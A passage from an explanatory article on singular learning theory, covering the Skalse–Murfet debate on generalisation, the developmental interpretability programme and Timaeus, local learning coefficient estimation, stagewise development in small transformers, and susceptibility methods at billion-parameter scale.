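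Skalse's counterexample was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. Each of the five coefficients is a product of one to five parameters. The constant function 1 and x⁴ both pass through the single data point (1, 1), and Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ, which is wrong if taken literally. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, then by the rules for sums and products from the previous section, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether it is zero or not. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, and only the multiplicity differs.

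However, the example is easy to repair. In the model f(x) = a³ + bx, the constant function 1 has λ = 1, while f(x) = x has λ = 2/3, because a³ is very flat near a = 0. Murfet did not dispute that such models exist, but replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, which is different from the length of the shortest program for the function.

Murfet then separated two questions. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but considered it far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse said this was a better statement of the criticism than the post's. Murfet also conceded that people at the Berkeley meeting had believed SLT had settled the second question, and that some introductory posts had done too little to prevent the misunderstanding. Patrick Foré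 of the University of Amsterdam suggested a table comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently provides.

The replies offered a partial link between λ and simplicity. Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and pointed to the ReLU experiment, where the posterior concentrated on one neuron rather than two. Another commenter argued more generally that if a narrow network generated the data, a wider one has spare neurons that can vary freely, so its λ is lower. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles a small neural network. It does, but an explanation of generalisation needs some assumption about the world, and Skalse's own account assumes that real problems tend to have simple solutions. His account also claims that simple functions take up far more of a network's parameter space than complex ones. A commenter objected that the mathematical argument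 for this claim gives only an upper limit on the share of complex functions. The limit applies equally to polynomial models, so it cannot explain why networks do better.

Skalse's complaint about infinite data is partly right. Classical theory already explains good performance in the limit, because it guarantees that a learner with a finite VC dimension will generalise given enough data. But this guarantee does not predict which polygon a model will learn at n = 500. Murfet thought that whether the formula is useful at realistic sample sizes was an empirical question, and he found the toy model encouraging, though it has few parameters. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with very many parameters, the formula's error at finite n could be enormous.

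Skalse also doubted that the most singular points dominate in practice, since the theorem needs an analytic loss and ReLU networks don't have one. Larsson's result confirms the pull towards singular points for analytic losses, but its proof depends on analyticity, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks.

Skalse was less worried than the theory's supporters about the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling, which he thought was too small to matter much. Murfet thought the difference was larger, and the missing hexagon in the toy model is evidence for his view.

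They agreed that the theory was more promising for phase transitions, and Skalse would not have been surprised if it explained grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but much later abruptly starts to do well on new ones. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) have since examined grokking in small networks that add numbers modulo a prime p and use squaring in place of ReLU. They derived that, in the typical case, a network with K neurons has λ = K(3p − 1)/2, unless it is so wide that extra neurons add nothing. Solutions with fewer distinct neurons therefore have a lower λ.

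According to Cullen and colleagues, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, but the posterior favours the generalising one because it has the lower λ. The dataset stays the same throughout training, so a growing n cannot trigger the switch from one to the other. They attribute the timing to the dynamics of SGD, and measure it rather than derive it. In their experiments, the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalisation.

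## How the recordings led viewers into developmental interpretability

The organisers used the summit to announce a research programme called developmental interpretability. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) described it in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* on 12 July 2023. Mechanistic interpretability, the subject of Gerraty's talk, usually analyses a network after training. The new programme would follow a network through training and explain its structure one phase transition at a time, much as embryologists explain an organism by the steps of its growth. They wrote that the summit's recorded lectures were the best place for newcomers to start.

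They concentrated on transitions because other researchers had already reported several, including the formation of induction heads, and because quantities such as λ should make them easy to spot. They also hoped that different networks would go through the same transitions, as all mice grow the same organs. Their central conjecture was that most of the sudden changes in training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. They admitted this was far from obvious, since a training run resembles a single particle, and physics has no phase transitions for a single particle.

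The plan began with six months of sanity checks. The team would collect examples of transitions, first in the toy model of superposition, then in induction heads. The lecture High 4 had covered preliminary work on the toy model. At each transition they would try to sort the weights into those that change state, those that control the change, and those that are not involved. After that they would build finer measuring tools. If all this worked, evaluators would know when and where in a network to look for dangerous capabilities, and might be able to stop a training run in time.

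The post also listed ways developmental interpretability could fail. Most important structures might form gradually rather than in transitions. Transitions might be too frequent to sort through, or so large that each involved most of the network. Structures might also form in transitions but be too isolated to add up to an understanding of the whole network. Hoogland and colleagues addressed the worry about size by citing evidence that models can learn well even when training is restricted to a very low-dimensional subspace.

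Readers disagreed about the emphasis on transitions. John Wentworth thought the post undersold their importance. He argued that a network changes slowly enough between transitions for an observer to extrapolate, so safety problems get hard at the transitions. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment but would have centred it on generalisation. Like Skalse, Kosoy thought SLT still had to explain what sets neural networks apart from other singular models. Another commenter asked whether researchers could anticipate a transition. Murfet replied that in the toy model a transition seemed to show up in λ earlier than in the loss, but he did not know whether that was early enough to detect a structure as it started to form.

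### The recordings after the summit

Carroll's posts, written to accompany the Primer, linked to the lectures on YouTube, but the link later broke. When a reader reported this, Carroll explained that the playlist had "splintered a bit", gave a link to the channel that still held the lectures, and promised to update the post.

The next conference ran from 5 to 12 November 2023 at Wytham Abbey in Oxford. In the call for applications, the organisers strongly recommended introductory reading such as Carroll's companion posts, and said participants might also benefit from watching several of the lectures.

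On 22 October 2023 Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus, an institution with a $142,000 grant to pursue the agenda that Murfet had established. They wrote that the strongest critique they knew of was that, although phase transitions do occur in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment. In the comments, a team member wrote that no one had yet established Bayesian phase transitions outside toy networks, though the team was reasonably confident that they existed. The team expected to find the big transitions first, but there was a risk that the ones that matter for alignment might all be small, and studying those would take enormous computing power or much better ideas.

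The lectures are a minor part of the organisation's reading list. Everyone starts with a written dialogue that introduces the theory. *Learn about SLT* offers the conference lectures only as a bonus, apart from High 1 and the optional High 3.

It is hard to tell how many people entered the field through the recordings. There seem to be no published viewing figures, and no researcher seems to have publicly credited the lectures with bringing them into the field. The few identifiable viewers include Lang, Schulz and Filan, and Filan already knew the organisers well enough to review a draft of their July 2023 post. The main evidence that the recordings brought people into the field is therefore that the organisers recommended them.

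A mathematician starting now could read the dialogue and then Carroll's posts before doing the pen-and-paper exercises Zach Furman published in August 2024. *Learn about SLT* lists both the posts and the exercises as essential. The Low lectures fit well after the exercises, because someone who has calculated a few learning coefficients will find the zeta function easier to follow. Watanabe's 2022 survey comes next and his 2009 monograph last. Levine offers a newer route, written for mathematicians, that continues to the local learning coefficient.

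An engineer can postpone most of that. After the dialogue, they can read the papers on estimating the local learning coefficient, work through the example notebooks in the `devinterp` library, and then move on to their own models. It helps to watch High 1 before reading the paper on the toy model, because the paper relies on the lecture's argument. It also helps to practise early on deep linear networks, which just multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficients of these networks, so the engineer can spot a badly tuned estimate at once.

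### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The methods in the lectures on λ work for functions that someone can write down and simplify, but not for a trained network with millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) published a practical method two months after the Primer, in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the volume definition of λ to a small neighbourhood of one parameter w*, usually the trained weights.

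The method first draws samples from a distribution concentrated near w*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

Here L_n is the average loss on n data points, β = 1/log n flattens the posterior, and γ sets how strongly the samples stay close to w*. Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

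The rest is simple. Average the loss over the T samples, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ [ (1/T) Σ L_n(w_t) − L_n(w*) ].

An example with one weight shows why this works. If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the samples follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The average excess loss is then also 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. With the flatter loss w⁴, the samples spread further but their loss rises less, and the same calculation gives 1/4. Both results agree with the volumes.

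The multiplicity m can make the estimate of λ inaccurate. For the loss a²b² on the unit square, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Even a perfect sampler with access to the true average loss would return about 0.36 at n = 1,000 and 0.42 at n = 1,000,000. The error shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/log n.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and accurately recovered the known LLC values. When they trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimated LLC and better accuracy on new images. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a network, so the estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, a 2026 paper, adds that no theorem guarantees that the SGLD sampler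 converges, and that it is hard to check whether it has without a known answer.

### Stages in small transformers

The first large application was to transformers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with about three million parameters and estimated its LLC throughout training. They divided the run into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for what changed in each stage.

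| Training steps | What the language model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions from the current token (a word or part of one) alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, and the use of position in the text |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit for copying earlier patterns |

They found no notable change in a fifth stage. A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In the first 1,000 steps it learned the best guess it could make without using the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

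This supports one of the programme's main hopes, that the LLC can flag a change before anyone knows what to look for. But the stages do not mark where a structure begins. The heads of the induction circuit started to work together during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's output or attention patterns. The LLC also fell in the language model's third stage and late in the regression model's training, and no theory of how networks develop explained this. The free energy formula allows λ to fall while the loss stays constant, but Hoogland and colleagues left a full explanation as an open problem. They had two case studies and had not shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

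Another technical problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training is usually not at one. If the sampler moves to points with lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative. A strong enough pull towards w* kept the estimates stable in these experiments.

A refined LLC followed later in 2024. One version freezes all the weights except those of a single component, and another measures the loss on a different dataset. Hoogland told Filan that in two-layer language models, heads with different jobs had recognisably different LLC curves. When the loss was measured on computer code, the LLC of the induction heads jumped and the heads separated, and one of them specialised in syntax such as punctuation. The method also helped the team find a circuit for matching nested brackets and quotation marks, although they still disabled heads to confirm that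 the two layers worked together.

### From transitions to training data

In the same interview Hoogland described developmental interpretability as only one part of the work on SLT for alignment. Another part would study how the geometry around a network's weights at a single moment changes when the data change. The role of data became central in 2025. That February, Timaeus said it aimed to understand how training data ultimately give rise to a model's behaviour. On this view, patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes the course of training, and training shapes the algorithms in the final weights.

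Hoogland (2025) gave the reasons in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Developers make models safer with the same methods they use to make them more capable, changing only the data. Training one architecture on different data gives very different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn similar representations. Controlling what a model learns therefore requires understanding how the data affect it.

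The main new tool is the susceptibility, which measures how a part of the network would respond to a small change in the data. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, take the change to be a little extra weight on one token in one context. Nobody has to retrain the network. The researcher samples weights near the trained ones, as in LLC estimation, and calculates

χ = −Cov( φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ),

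where φ is a measurement on the component, such as the rise in loss when its weights move, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and L is the average loss. Suppose the samples that raise φ also raise the loss on that token by more than the average. Then χ is negative, which suggests that the component helps to predict the token. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Garrett Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities for about 164,000 tokens per dataset, drawn from 160 passages.

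Susceptibilities may also help researchers choose a change in the data that would shift the network's structure in a desired way. Researchers can arrange them in a table, with a row for each component and a column for each pattern in the data. The table predicts how the structure would shift after a small change in the data, so inverting it gives the approximate change needed for a given shift. The method is linear, so it should be most reliable for small changes. George Wang and Murfet call it "patterning", and their January 2026 paper on it is listed first on the community's site, *Developmental Interpretability*.

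Meanwhile, researchers found other uses for the LLC. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* relates it to practical ways of compressing networks, and Elliott and colleagues used it to follow their cheese-finding agent.

By late 2026, researchers had applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), none of these researchers could check their results against an independently identified mechanism. To supply one, Ji, Wang and Sun intervened on Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters and 154 public training checkpoints, and identified a five-stage circuit for matching nested brackets. They then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 attention heads and other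 components at every checkpoint.

During training, the curvature of the loss around a component tended to change when the component's causal effect on the predictions changed. The median correlation was 0.51, but much of it came from a model-wide trend, so it is less useful for identifying which component is forming. Two finer measures did distinguish individual components, but one of them, a count of the directions that the data constrain, did not track the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

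Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with the usual sampler. At standard settings it moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. With a pull strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on where the samples fell. Their formula for a quadratic loss shows why. A direction with curvature μ adds

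½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, which is close to 1/2 when γ is small and close to zero when γ is large. They avoided the problem by confining the samples to a region where the predictions stay the same.

The correlation of 0.51 supports the idea that geometry reflects mechanism. It is weaker evidence for the part of SLT that goes beyond curvature, because classical statistics already measures curvature. The best evidence for that part still comes from a much smaller model, the 50,000-parameter regression model, where the LLC revealed stage boundaries that curvature-based statistics missed.
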